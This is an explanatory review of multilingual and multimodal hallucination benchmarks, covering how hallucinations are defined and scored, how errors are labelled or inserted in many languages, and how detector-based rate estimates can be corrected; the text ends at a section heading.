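# Multilingual and multimodal hallucination benchmarks

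## What counts as a hallucination, and how is it scored?

A hallucination is fluent output from an AI model that is false or that the source given to the model does not support. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, write one token (a word, part of a word or a single character) at a time. Each token is a likely continuation of the ones before it, but a likely continuation can be false. Hallucination benchmarks measure how often models hallucinate, using a fixed set of inputs and rules for scoring the outputs.

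Most early benchmarks were in English and tested only text. Some newer ones cover other languages, including low-resource languages, which have little digital text for training or checking a model. Others test multimodal models, which take images, sound or video as input as well as text. These newer benchmarks borrow most of their definitions and scoring rules from the English ones, and some of those rules give odd results even in English.

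### False, or merely unsupported

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it first described translations unrelated to the source sentence. Work on summarisation then adopted it. Image captioning models had a similar problem of naming things absent from the picture, and researchers were counting these errors with a measure called CHAIR before today's multimodal models existed. "Hallucination" came to mean plain untruth as well only as models became more capable.

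"Hallucination" can therefore now mean a failure of either factuality or grounding. A statement is factual if it is true of the world, and grounded if the text, image, sound or video that the model received supports it. Many papers call grounding "faithfulness". A statement can easily have one property without the other. For example, a model might be asked to summarise, in Spanish, a Spanish news item that wrongly gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. The statement "La capital de Australia es Sídney" would be grounded but false. If the model wrote "La capital de Australia es Canberra" instead, a strict summarisation benchmark would mark this true statement as a hallucination because the news item doesn't support it.

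When the input is an image, the model's output is checked against the picture instead of an article. *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) discusses a photograph that a model described incorrectly. The model mentioned benches and a fence that were not there (object errors), called the blossoms pink when they were another colour (an attribute error), and said people were standing around a woman watching her when they were not (a relation error). The wrong colour counts as an error even though blossoms are often pink. Leaving out something that is in the picture is also a failing, but most studies of object hallucination do not count it.

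Some errors fit neither check neatly. *FFE-Hallu* (2026), a benchmark of Persian idioms and proverbs, tests whether models invent proverbs or endorse invented ones. A plausible invented proverb is a false claim about Persian, but external fact-checking does not reliably expose it, because the checker has to know the language and the culture.

Every benchmark therefore needs a reference source, the document or answer key against which someone checks the output. Under Liu and colleagues' definition of hallucination, a benchmark must specify what counts as true, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. An output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard. Claims can also be "unknown", and these don't count as hallucinations, which makes the definition narrower than the usual one. In one of their examples, a model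 invents a capital for Freedonia, a fictional country in a Marx Brothers film, and adds that two million people live there. The capital is false because, according to the article given to the model, Freedonia has no real capital, while the population is unknown. A benchmark that penalises every claim the source doesn't support would count both as hallucinations.

In many papers, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic one adds something that can't be verified, though usage varies. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the lack of agreed categories as an obstacle to benchmarking.

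A hallucination rate depends as much on the unit being scored as on the definition of a hallucination. If an answer makes ten claims and one is false, the rate is 10% when scored by claim and 100% when scored by answer. Tokens are an especially awkward unit for comparing languages, since the same sentence usually breaks into more tokens in a low-resource language than in English.

### Answering tests and recognition tests

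An answering test has a model produce text and counts the errors in it. One example is HalluHard, which The Decoder described in *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. It starts conversations from 950 questions on law, medicine, research and programming, and checks whether the sources the model cites exist and whether they support its claims. In a recognition test, the model is given a finished text and must say whether it contains an error, and sometimes where the error is.

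A model that does this second job is a detector. A judge model has the narrower task of deciding whether an answer is correct, and is usually given the reference answer. Tests that have models answer thousands of questions depend on judges because marking the replies by hand would take too long.

Detectors can miss errors and raise false alarms, so researchers score them with two numbers. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated items that the detector flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is closer to the lower one. For example, if 50 out of 100 texts contain an error and a detector flags 40 texts, 30 of them correctly, its precision is 75%, its recall is 60% and its F1 is about 67%. A program that flags all 100 texts has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%,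 and its F1 is also 67%. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what score flagging every item would get on the same data.

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, built HALUCHECK, a large recognition test in Chinese and English. They had language models plant errors in Wikipedia passages and in answers to factual questions, then asked fourteen models to find them. A reply of "uncertain" was allowed and earned half a point. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 84% in Chinese and 85% in English. Most of the others scored between 50% and 70%, and random guessing would score 50%.

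Another part of HALUCHECK consists of encyclopedia-style entries about invented people and things. On the English entries, Gemini 3 Flash has a recall of 94% and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro only 53%, but Pro answered "uncertain" 93% of the time. The published recall figures are exactly what half credit for each "uncertain" answer would give. If Qiu and colleagues scored the answers this way, neither model accepted any invented entry as real, and the gap comes entirely from Pro answering "uncertain" more often.

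A high recognition score does not show that a model rarely hallucinates in its own answers. Qiu and colleagues compared how well each model located planted errors in Chinese text with how accurate its own Chinese descriptions of people and things were, and found a correlation of 0.83. That is strong, which makes sense because both tasks draw on the same facts. But the correlation is imperfect, and it can't be used to work out any model's error rate, since it would be the same if every model's rate doubled.

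There is also a theoretical reason to expect a gap. *Why language models hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025; later published in *Nature*) argues that producing valid output is in a sense harder than judging it, because a model writing an answer must implicitly decide whether each candidate answer is valid. A recognition test removes most of those decisions. It also gives the model a hint by raising the possibility that something is wrong.

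Recognition scores can reflect flaws in a benchmark's data instead of the ability to recognize hallucinations. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) got near-perfect scores on widely used detection benchmarks with a crude program that only measures how similar texts are, because the way the data was constructed gave away the answers. Once they controlled for this, most established detection methods did about as well as chance. Their results suggest that a good part of the reported progress in detection came from faults in the tests.

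### Scoring short factual answers

Hallucinations are easiest to count on short questions with one right answer, and the standard design comes from OpenAI. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen et al., 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions for which two people independently reached the same answer. A judge model compares each reply with the reference answer and gives it one of three grades.

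One question in Wei and colleagues' benchmark is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The answer "Wout Weghorst" is graded "correct". A reply that names Weghorst but adds that Virgil van Dijk may also have scored is graded "incorrect", because hedging does not cancel a contradiction. "I don't know" is graded "not attempted". Read literally, the definition of "not attempted" also covers an incomplete answer that contradicts nothing, so the grade is slightly broader than abstention (declining to answer or admitting ignorance). Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the judge on two. They estimated the benchmark's own error rate at around 3%.

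*Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) then adopted the three grades almost unchanged, as did the Hungarian benchmark *OpenHuEval* (2025) and *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025).

Combining the three grades into one number causes problems. Here *c* is the number of correct answers, *w* the number of wrong ones, *u* the number of abstentions and *n* the total number of questions. A hypothetical model is asked 100 questions in each of two languages. In language A it answers all 100 and gets 60 right. In language B it answers only 50 and gets 35 right.

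| Measure | Formula | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *c* / *n* | 60% | 35% |
| SimpleQA F-score | 2*c* / (*n* + *c* + *w*) | 60% | 47% |
| Wrong answers per question | *w* / *n* | 40% | 15% |
| Wrong answers per attempt | *w* / (*c* + *w*) | 40% | 30% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all replies that are not correct | *w* / (*w* + *u*) | 100% | 23% |

A scores higher on accuracy and F-score, while B has the lower hallucination rate on the other three measures, even though each model is the same in every row.

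Real models show the same pattern. In the original SimpleQA results, GPT-4o answered 38% of the questions correctly and 61% incorrectly, and almost never abstained. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 29% right and 36% wrong, and abstained on the rest. Their F-scores were close, at 38 and 35, but by the last measure in the table their hallucination rates work out at 98% for GPT-4o and 51% for Claude.

That last measure needs care because it gets quoted as "the hallucination rate". It comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, use a fourth grade, partially correct, for answers that are accurate but not detailed enough. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by the total of incorrect answers, partially correct answers and unattempted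 questions. Correct answers are left out, so a model that got 99 questions right out of 100 and the last one wrong would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

In April 2026 The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model on AA-Omniscience, 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%. That rate applies only to the 43% of questions that the model did not get right, so it gave wrong answers to about 37% of all the questions, which is still a lot. The hallucination rate is a fair measure of how often a model without the right answer gives a wrong one instead of declining to answer. Wrong answers per question is a better guide to how often a user will meet a falsehood. Wrong answers per attempt, which excludes questions the model declined, shows how far to trust an answer it has already given.

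The SimpleQA F-score has a different weakness, which is that it rewards guessing. It is the harmonic mean of overall accuracy and accuracy on attempted questions. Wei and colleagues concede that a model scoring below 50% always gains by guessing when it is at least half sure. The threshold is actually lower, because a guess raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current score. Suppose that in language B the model stops abstaining, guesses at the other 50 questions and gets 13 of them right. Its F-score rises from 47% to 48%, while its wrong answers increase from 15 to 52.

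A fixed penalty for wrong answers closes this loophole, but the size of the penalty has to be chosen. Jackson and colleagues' Omniscience Index adds one point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for an abstention, so it equals 100 × (*c* − *w*) / *n*. Languages A and B tie at 20 on this index, but A would score higher with a penalty of half a point, and B with a penalty of two. The choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which no formula can determine. The index also gives zero to a model that declines every question, which would have placed such a model fourth among the 36 that Jackson and colleagues first tested.

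The current leaders also differ by measure. In version 1.1 of the test, from October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy (68%), Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate (4%), and Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, as the index is now called (54).

All of these numbers depend on how readily a model abstains, which depends partly on the wording of the test. AA-Omniscience instructs models to answer only if they are confident. In contrast, since August 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI has run *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions, with a prompt that tells models the exercise is a guessing game and asks for their best guess. Before that, Epoch AI gave models only the question, and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. Among the models that Epoch AI retested with the new prompt, abstention fell from 15%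 on average to under 1%. Wording can also affect comparisons between languages, since a translated prompt may encourage guessing more or less strongly than the original, which would change the hallucination rate even if the model's knowledge stayed the same.

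## How are hallucinations labelled in text in many languages?

To test a detector, researchers need text in which they already know where the hallucinations are. People can mark them in real model output, or a model can insert errors into correct text. A third method uses translation, where the source sentence shows what the output should contain. The method affects how common errors are in the test data and how easy they are to spot.

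### Marking errors in real output

Mu-SHROOM, described in *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues, 2025), was a 2025 competition for hallucination detectors in 14 languages, with 2,618 submissions from 43 teams. For each language, an organiser who knew it picked Wikipedia pages and wrote one question about each, with a definite answer such as a name or a number. The organisers used openly available models (38 across all the languages) to generate several answers to each question, and chose one to label. Ten languages have 50 answers for development and about 150 for testing. Catalan, Czech, Basque and Farsi have only about 100 test answers each.

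Annotators compared each answer with Wikipedia and highlighted the fewest characters that would have to change to make it correct. These highlights are called span labels. The models received only the question, so the labels mostly concern factuality. A true detail that Wikipedia omits still counts as a hallucination.

In most languages, the same three people labelled every answer. Each Spanish test answer had six annotators. For English and Chinese, the organisers used large pools of people who each labelled about 20 answers, so English answers had up to 12 annotators and Chinese answers up to six.

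Annotators often disagree about where an error begins and ends. Suppose an answer says that a bridge opened on "12 May 1932", while Wikipedia gives only the year, 1934. One annotator marks the final "2", another marks "1932", and a third marks the whole date because the page doesn't support the day either. Vázquez and colleagues made soft labels, which record the share of annotators who marked each character. Here the last digit gets 100%, the rest of the year 67% and "12 May" 33%. They also made hard labels, which keep only the characters that more than half of the annotators marked, here "1932".

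The main score, intersection over union, is the number of characters marked in both the detector's spans and the hard labels, divided by the number marked in either. If the true span covers characters 10 to 19 and the detector marks 15 to 24, they share 5 of 15 characters and the score is 0.33. A detector can find an error and still score badly. In the bridge example, marking the whole date would score 4 out of 11, or 0.36. A second score uses the soft labels to measure whether the detector is most confident about the characters that the most people marked.

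The table shows the best overlap score in each language, next to the score for simply marking every character.

| Language | Agreement between annotators | Marking every character | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.79 |
| Hindi | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| Catalan | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| Farsi | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Arabic | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| English | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
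| Finnish | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| French | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Swedish | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| German | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Basque | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Chinese | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Czech | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Spanish | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.53 |

The raw scores are a poor guide to the languages in which detectors work best. A trivial program that marks every character as hallucinated earns a score equal to the average share of an answer that is hallucinated, and that share varies a lot between languages. In Swedish it is 54%, and the winning detector scored only about 0.1 more than the trivial program. In Spanish, the hardest language going by the last column, it is 19%, and the winner scored almost three times as much as the trivial program.

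The agreement figures also need careful reading. For every character that anyone marked, Vázquez and colleagues took the share of annotators who marked it, and then averaged these shares. The bridge example would get 0.48, about the same as English, even though all three annotators agree that the year is wrong. The lowest possible figure also depends on the number of annotators. It is 0.33 with three annotators and 0.08 with 12. When Vázquez and colleagues recalculated agreement in English, Spanish and Chinese using fewer annotators, it rose, but not enough to close the gap with the other languages. They suggest that working conditions may also have contributed (the English and Chinese annotators, unlike the rest, had no briefing session), or that hallucinations in well-resourced languages are somehow different, but their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

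The final rankings are also uncertain. When the organisers repeatedly resampled the Arabic test answers, the winning team beat the runner-up only 65% of the time. The winning Spanish system had a soft-label score of 0.01, which it would have matched by giving every character the same probability. The evidence that retrieving documents helps is stronger. A randomly chosen submission that retrieved outside documents had about a 70% chance of outscoring one that didn't.

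Mu-SHROOM's main dataset can't be used to estimate how often models hallucinate, because the organisers chose answers that seemed to contain errors. In Farsi, Finnish, French, Hindi and Italian, every test answer has a hard-labelled hallucination. To see how common mistakes are without this selection, Vázquez and colleagues counted them in random samples of 100 answers in nine languages. Factual mistakes ranged from 46 in Basque to 97 in Arabic.

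Basque looks best here, possibly because garbled sentences make fewer clear claims that could be false. It had 68 fluency errors, far more than any other language. The samples came from different models in different languages, so they can't be used to rank languages. Most came from small open models of 2023 and 2024, and current models may do much better.

### Inserting errors into correct text

Synthetic hallucinations, which are errors inserted on purpose, take less work to label because their location and type are known in advance. Datasets can therefore cover many more languages. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, generated synthetic datasets in 215 languages for training detectors. Tests built from synthetic errors can also use the same errors in every language.

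*Multi-Hall-SA* (Ralethe and Buys, 2026) covers English, isiZulu, isiXhosa, Sepedi and Sesotho. It uses South African government web pages that exist in English and the other languages. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked out facts that appeared in both versions of a page, then made the same change to both, altering a time, a number, a place, or the name of an organisation or person. One altered statement says that the Department of Social Development issues identity documents, when the Department of Home Affairs actually issues them.

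Each language has 1,750 true statements and 1,750 altered ones. For each South African language, two native or near-native speakers checked 500 pairs of statements. Both annotators accepted 90% of the pairs, so a small part of any model's error rate may come from flaws in the benchmark.

Ralethe and Buys then had four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters judge each statement without a source to check it against. Google's Gemma 3 did best, with an F1 of 86% in English and between 71% (Sepedi) and 78% (isiXhosa) in the other languages. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 72% in English and between 51% and 59% in the others, below the 67% it would have got by flagging every statement.

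Most of the drop came from missed errors. On average, for 22% of the altered statements, the models caught the error in English but missed it in the other language. Only 5% of the true statements were accepted in English but flagged in the other language. Because the content is matched across languages, these differences are good evidence that the language itself affects detection.

Ralethe and Buys also tried adding relevant facts to the prompt. With those facts, the average F1 gap between English and the other four languages narrowed from about 13 points to about 6. This is a reduction of roughly half, a little less than their headline figure of 59%. They describe the improvement as an upper limit because real search systems would not find the right facts so reliably.

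Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built *Halluverse-M3* in English, Arabic, Hindi and Turkish. They machine-translated English answers and dialogue summaries, and native speakers removed the bad translations. GPT-4o then inserted one error into each text: a wrong name, a wrong relationship (such as a reversed order of events), or a whole invented statement. Two native speakers per language checked the results. They rejected more of the Turkish and Hindi texts, largely because GPT-4o's changes to relationships had made the sentences ungrammatical. The benchmark therefore under-represents relationship errors in Hindi and Turkish, and their share of the texts doesn't reflect how often models make them.

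The task in Halluverse-M3 is also easier than ordinary detection, because a model sees the correct text beside the altered one and has to name only the type of error, not decide whether there is one. Guessing would be right about a third of the time. GPT-4o did best, scoring 89% on English answers and 81% on Hindi answers, and 80% on English summaries and 72% on Hindi summaries. But GPT-4o had written the errors, and Abdaljalil and colleagues acknowledge that this may have helped it. The differences between languages are more convincing, because all 14 models scored highest in English and lowest in Hindi on both answers and summaries.

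For Bengali, *BenHalluEval* (Adib, Sani and colleagues, 2026) compares 12,000 hallucinated texts written by GPT-5.4 with 4,000 correct ones. The four tasks are answering questions in Bengali, answering the same questions in a mixture of Bengali and English, summarising health queries, and solving maths problems. The paper tests seven models as detectors and scores false alarms and misses separately. The combined score is the average of the two error rates, so 0% is perfect and a model that always gives the same verdict gets 50%.

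On the Bengali questions, Mistral Nemo missed only 20% of the hallucinated answers, the second-best result of the seven models, but it also flagged 88% of the correct answers. On the maths problems, it missed 97% of the errors and flagged just 2% of the correct solutions. A benchmark with only hallucinated texts would have made Mistral Nemo look excellent on the questions and useless on the maths, although it barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones on either. GPT-4.1 mini was the only model with low rates of both errors on the Bengali questions, with 14% false alarms and 17% misses.

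Some of the misses in BenHalluEval result from how the benchmark defines a hallucination. Two of its four kinds of wrong answer are answers to a different question and answers with the wrong level of detail. In Adib and colleagues' examples, the "hallucinated" answer to a question about the number of players in a cricket team is "Some", and the answer to a question about the capital of Bangladesh is "Bangladesh is a South Asian country". These are bad answers, but neither is false, so a detector that looks only for falsehoods would pass them and be marked wrong.

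The mixed-language task may have a different flaw. Several models did much better on it than on the Bengali version, with Qwen2.5 32B's misses falling from 66% to 31%. Adib and colleagues suggest that Roman letters bring out the models' stronger English abilities. However, they describe keeping the correct answers in Bengali script while GPT-5.4 wrote the hallucinated ones in Roman letters, though elsewhere they write that only the script of the question changed. If the answers did differ in script, the models may have been more likely to flag the Romanised ones for that reason alone. A Bengali detection competition has since adopted parts of the method, according to *Bengali Hallucination Detection with Retrieval and Programs* (2026), so it would be worth checking its data for the same problem.

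### Do inserted errors resemble real ones?

Inserted errors are usually simpler than real ones. Each text in Multi-Hall-SA and Halluverse-M3 has exactly one altered detail or added claim. In Mu-SHROOM's real answers, the hallucinated part makes up between 19% and 54% of the text on average, depending on the language. Those figures are inflated because the organisers favoured answers with errors, but one bad answer can clearly still contain a lot of invented material. Ralethe and Buys concede that real errors often compound in ways that single changes can't reproduce.

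Inserted errors can also leave clues unrelated to truth. In one of Adib and colleagues' examples, the correct answer to when the Padma Bridge opened is "2022", while the hallucinated answer is a full sentence giving 2019. Their instructions to GPT-5.4 allowed hallucinated answers to be about five words longer than the correct ones. If that pattern is common, a detector trained on such data could do well by flagging long answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu exploited the same kind of weakness in other detection benchmarks with a crude similarity program.

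Real hallucinations may also be harder to catch than inserted errors, which a model writes because it was told to write something wrong. A model produces a real hallucination because it assigned the words a high probability, and a similar model used as the detector may do the same. None of these three benchmarks includes real hallucinations for comparison, so the size of the difference is unknown. I would trust their comparisons between languages, especially the matched ones in Multi-Hall-SA, more than their estimates of how many real errors a detector would catch.

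### Comparing a translation with its source

In translation, an annotator who reads both languages can usually check the output against the source text without researching any facts. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (2022) describes a German–English dataset that reserves "hallucination" for severe errors, which is close to the term's original meaning. The dataset has about 3,400 translations, all from one small translation model. People judged 323 of them to be hallucinations and 1,044 to have less severe errors.

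*HalOmi* (2023) provided manual labels for hallucinations and omissions in several languages. Its translations came from a 600-million-parameter version of NLLB, Meta's dedicated translation model, according to *Enhanced Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation through Simple Detector Aggregation* (2024).

General-purpose language models make different mistakes from older translation systems, which often repeated themselves or produced babble. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) discusses language models that add fluent material to an otherwise sound translation. Sometimes they translate into the wrong language or fail to translate at all. Training a detector on HalOmi would expose it to errors from a much older kind of system.

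In October 2025, researchers at Alibaba argued that existing translation benchmarks had become too easy, and that many models' near-zero hallucination rates on them hid real weaknesses. They built a harder benchmark, HalloMTBench, for translation from English into 11 languages. Slator's *Alibaba Flags Hallucination Risks in Multilingual AI Translation* reports that 17 models had hallucination rates between 33% and nearly 60%, presumably counted per translation. GPT-4o mini had the lowest rate and ByteDance's Seed-X-PPO-7B the highest.

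Those rates don't show how often ordinary translations go wrong, because the researchers designed the benchmark to put models under stress. They also combine very different failures, since HalloMTBench counts added or omitted content, untranslated text and wrong-language errors all as hallucinations. Slator reports that Qwen3-Max tended to add material, while GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash were more likely to use the wrong language. An invented sentence in good Portuguese is much easier for a user to miss than a Portuguese translation that arrives in Spanish.

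In some languages, even ordinary text can make language models hallucinate. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) includes a preliminary look at their translations into English from Dinka, spoken mainly in South Sudan, and Kanuri, spoken around Lake Chad, and reports that hallucinations were prevalent. Some outputs were random, some were on the right topic but unrelated to the sentence, and others translated the sentence and then added to it. Many of the hallucinations had religious themes, and some were racist, sexist or violent. The near-zero hallucination rates on older benchmarks may therefore be due as much to the languages they covered as to the difficulty of their sentences.

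### From test scores to everyday use

A detector's warnings are less reliable when errors are rare in the text it checks. Averaged over the five languages in Multi-Hall-SA, Gemma 3 caught 73% of the altered statements, and its accuracy of 78% implies that it wrongly flagged about 16% of the true ones. Half of the statements were altered, so roughly four out of five of its flags were right. If only 5% of the statements had been false, about one in five of its flags would have been right.

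To work out which case applies, we need to know how often models hallucinate in a given language. Measuring this rate requires a random sample of real output, like the 100 answers per language that Vázquez and colleagues checked by hand, and the sample has to come from the model people are using. Benchmarks with inserted errors can't be used to measure this rate because their designers choose it, and HalloMTBench can't because it concentrates on hard cases.

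## How often do models hallucinate in long answers, language by language?

A long answer can contain dozens of claims, so checking it by hand takes far longer than grading a name or a date. To measure hallucination rates for long answers in many languages, researchers therefore use a detector and then have to allow for its mistakes. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) did this for 11 open models in 30 languages and found no sign that models hallucinate more in languages with less data, although other studies have found that they do.

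### A detector for 30 languages

The detector is a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. It reads a Wikipedia text followed by an answer, and labels each token of the answer as hallucinated or not. Its training data came from FAVA, an English dataset of about 30,000 passages with synthetic hallucinations. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues translated these passages into their 30 languages with Meta's NLLB and trained one detector on all the translations. It beat detectors each trained on a single language in the five languages they compared.

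They then built a benchmark, mFAVA, to measure the detector's accuracy. In each language, GPT-4 wrote short answers to 300 questions and inserted six kinds of errors: wrong names or numbers, wrong relationships, contradictions of known facts, inventions, opinions, and claims that the reference text can neither confirm nor refute.

Paid annotators also marked the errors in GPT-4's Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish texts, without seeing which parts GPT-4 had altered. About a third of the spans they marked were opinions or unverifiable claims. The study's hallucination rate therefore includes more than false statements, and a true detail can count as a hallucination if it is missing from the reference text.

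The researchers estimated hallucination rates on answers to a separate set of questions. They picked articles at random from each language's Wikipedia, excluding short and little-edited ones, and asked GPT-4 to write two questions about each. This produced 51,133 questions, usually between 1,500 and 2,000 per language, though Hindi has only 367. In a manual check in five languages, the article contained the answer to 98% of the questions checked. The 11 models tested have roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters and come from the Llama, Aya, EuroLLM, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families.

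### From flagged tokens to a rate

A detector flags some tokens wrongly and misses some hallucinations, so the share of tokens it flags can differ from the true hallucination rate. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues correct for both errors. Let *H* be the number of flagged tokens in a model's answers, *N* the total number of tokens, *P* the detector's precision and *R* its recall.

*P* × *H* is the number of correct flags. Dividing it by *R* gives the number of hallucinated tokens, including the ones the detector missed, and dividing by *N* turns this into a rate:

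estimated rate = (*P* × *H*) / (*R* × *N*)

For example, suppose a detector with 90% precision and 60% recall flags 1,000 of 10,000 tokens. About 900 of the flags are correct. Those 900 are about 60% of all the hallucinated tokens, so about 1,500 tokens are hallucinated, a rate of about 15%.

*H* and *N* come from the models' real answers, but *P* and *R* come from the texts that GPT-4 altered.

### What the estimates show

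Averaged over all 30 languages, the models' estimated hallucination rates were between 7% and 12% of tokens. The two Gemma models had the lowest rates and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 had the highest. Smaller models generally hallucinated more than larger ones, although the larger Gemma had a higher rate than the smaller one.

Sindhi had the lowest hallucination rate, at 5.83%, and Hebrew the highest, at 16.81%. Sindhi's low rate is surprising because its Wikipedia has only about 18,000 articles. Across the 30 languages, the rate did not correlate with the number of Wikipedia articles or with the language's share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages often used to train models.

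Models wrote longer answers in better-resourced languages. These answers contained more hallucinated tokens, but hallucinated tokens did not make up a larger share of the text (the correlation between answer length and hallucination rate was −0.05). A user might therefore see more errors per answer in these languages because the answers are longer.

The study also reports that models which officially support more languages hallucinate more, with a correlation of 0.88 and a p-value of 0.049. Together, these figures imply only about five data points, so a single unusual model family could have produced the result. The models range from Gemma, which officially supports only English, to EuroLLM, which supports 35 languages. These two also differ in training data and design, so the number of languages may have little to do with how much they hallucinate.

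### Does precision carry over to real answers?

The formula assumes that the detector is as precise on real answers as on the test texts. This is unlikely because precision falls when errors are rarer, as in the earlier Gemma 3 example. To illustrate the effect on the estimate, we can imagine a detector that catches 80% of hallucinated tokens and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, in both the test texts and real answers.

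| | Test texts | Real answers |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Hallucinated tokens | 3,000 | 800 |
| Correct flags | 2,400 | 640 |
| False alarms | 350 | 460 |
| Precision | 87% | 58% |

The detector behaves the same way in both columns, but its precision drops from 87% to 58%. If we put the test precision into the formula, we estimate 1,200 hallucinated tokens from the 1,100 flags in the real answers, a rate of 12%. The true rate is 8%.

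The formula also makes good and bad models look more alike. With this detector, a model that never hallucinated would get an estimated rate of 5.5% from false alarms alone, and a model with a true rate of 4% would get 8.7%. Doubling the true rate from 4% to 8% raises the estimate by only about 38%. Real differences between languages would shrink in the same way and would be hard to distinguish from differences in how well the detector works in each language.

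The texts in mFAVA seem to have many more errors than ordinary answers. GPT-4, which was instructed to write texts of only three to five sentences, inserted about 42,000 errors across the 30 languages, or nearly five per text. If the detector's recall is the same on real answers, the published rates are probably too high.

The correction multiplies the flagged share by precision divided by recall, a factor that also varies a lot between languages. On mFAVA's Hebrew texts, the detector had 83% precision but only 33% recall, which gives a factor of about 2.5. For Sindhi the factor is about 1.2. Working backwards from the published rates, the detector flagged roughly 6.7% of the tokens in Hebrew answers and 4.9% in Sindhi ones. The correction widened this gap from less than two percentage points to 11. The detector may have missed that many errors in Hebrew, but the evidence for this is 300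 questions' worth of text altered by GPT-4.

There is a better way to correct for false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using sensitivity, which is another name for recall, and specificity, the share of sound items that the detector leaves alone. Neither changes just because errors become rarer. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

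estimated rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the invented example, the flagged share is 11%, the specificity 95% and the sensitivity 80%. The formula gives 0.06 / 0.75 = 8%, which is the true rate.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this method becomes unstable when the denominator is small. With a recall of 33%, as in Hebrew, the denominator can't be larger than 0.33, so an error of one percentage point in the specificity would move the estimated rate by about three points. The method also assumes that real errors are as easy to catch as inserted ones. If the hypothetical detector caught only 60% of real errors, the estimate would be 5.9% instead of 8%.

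### How much do the human labels prove?

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues knew that their detector did much better on GPT-4's labels than on human ones. In German, for instance, its F1 was 90% on GPT-4's labels and 65% on human labels. They argue that the two sets of labels can still give similar estimates of the hallucination rate, because only the ratio of the detector's precision to its recall matters. To test this, they calculated the rates both ways for three models in the five languages with human labels. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.83.

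That correlation is less reassuring than it looks, because both sets of estimates use the same flagged tokens from the same real answers and differ only in the multiplier. Within a language, switching to human labels scales the estimates for all three models by the same proportion, so their order can't change. The 15 pairs of estimates therefore contain only five comparisons, one per language, which can be worked out from the published precision and recall figures.

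| Language | Multiplier from GPT-4's labels | Multiplier from human labels | Change in estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1.04 | 0.79 | −25% |
| Russian | 1.08 | 0.92 | −15% |
| Chinese | 1.21 | 1.31 | +8% |
| Arabic | 1.25 | 1.39 | +11% |
| Turkish | 1.07 | 1.19 | +11% |

If a model's estimated rate were 10% in both German and Turkish using GPT-4's labels, human labels would change it to about 7.5% in German and 11% in Turkish. These shifts are too small to overturn the finding that roughly a tenth of tokens are hallucinated, but large enough to reorder many of the languages. Their size in the other 25 languages is unknown.

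The human labels were not fully independent of GPT-4's either. To take part, annotators had to reach 40% agreement with GPT-4 on a trial set. Where five people had labelled the same text, the researchers kept the labels of the annotator who agreed most with GPT-4. Both choices would tend to bring the two sets of estimates closer together.

More importantly, the annotators labelled texts that GPT-4 had altered. They thought 41% of the errors they marked were likely or very likely to fool a reader, and 47% unlikely or very unlikely. Their labels can show whether people and GPT-4 agree about where the inserted errors are, but not how the detector performs on errors that models make by themselves. Measuring that would take human labels on a random sample of the models' real answers, ideally in Hebrew and Sindhi as well as in the five well-resourced languages.

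### Evidence that rates rise as data shrinks

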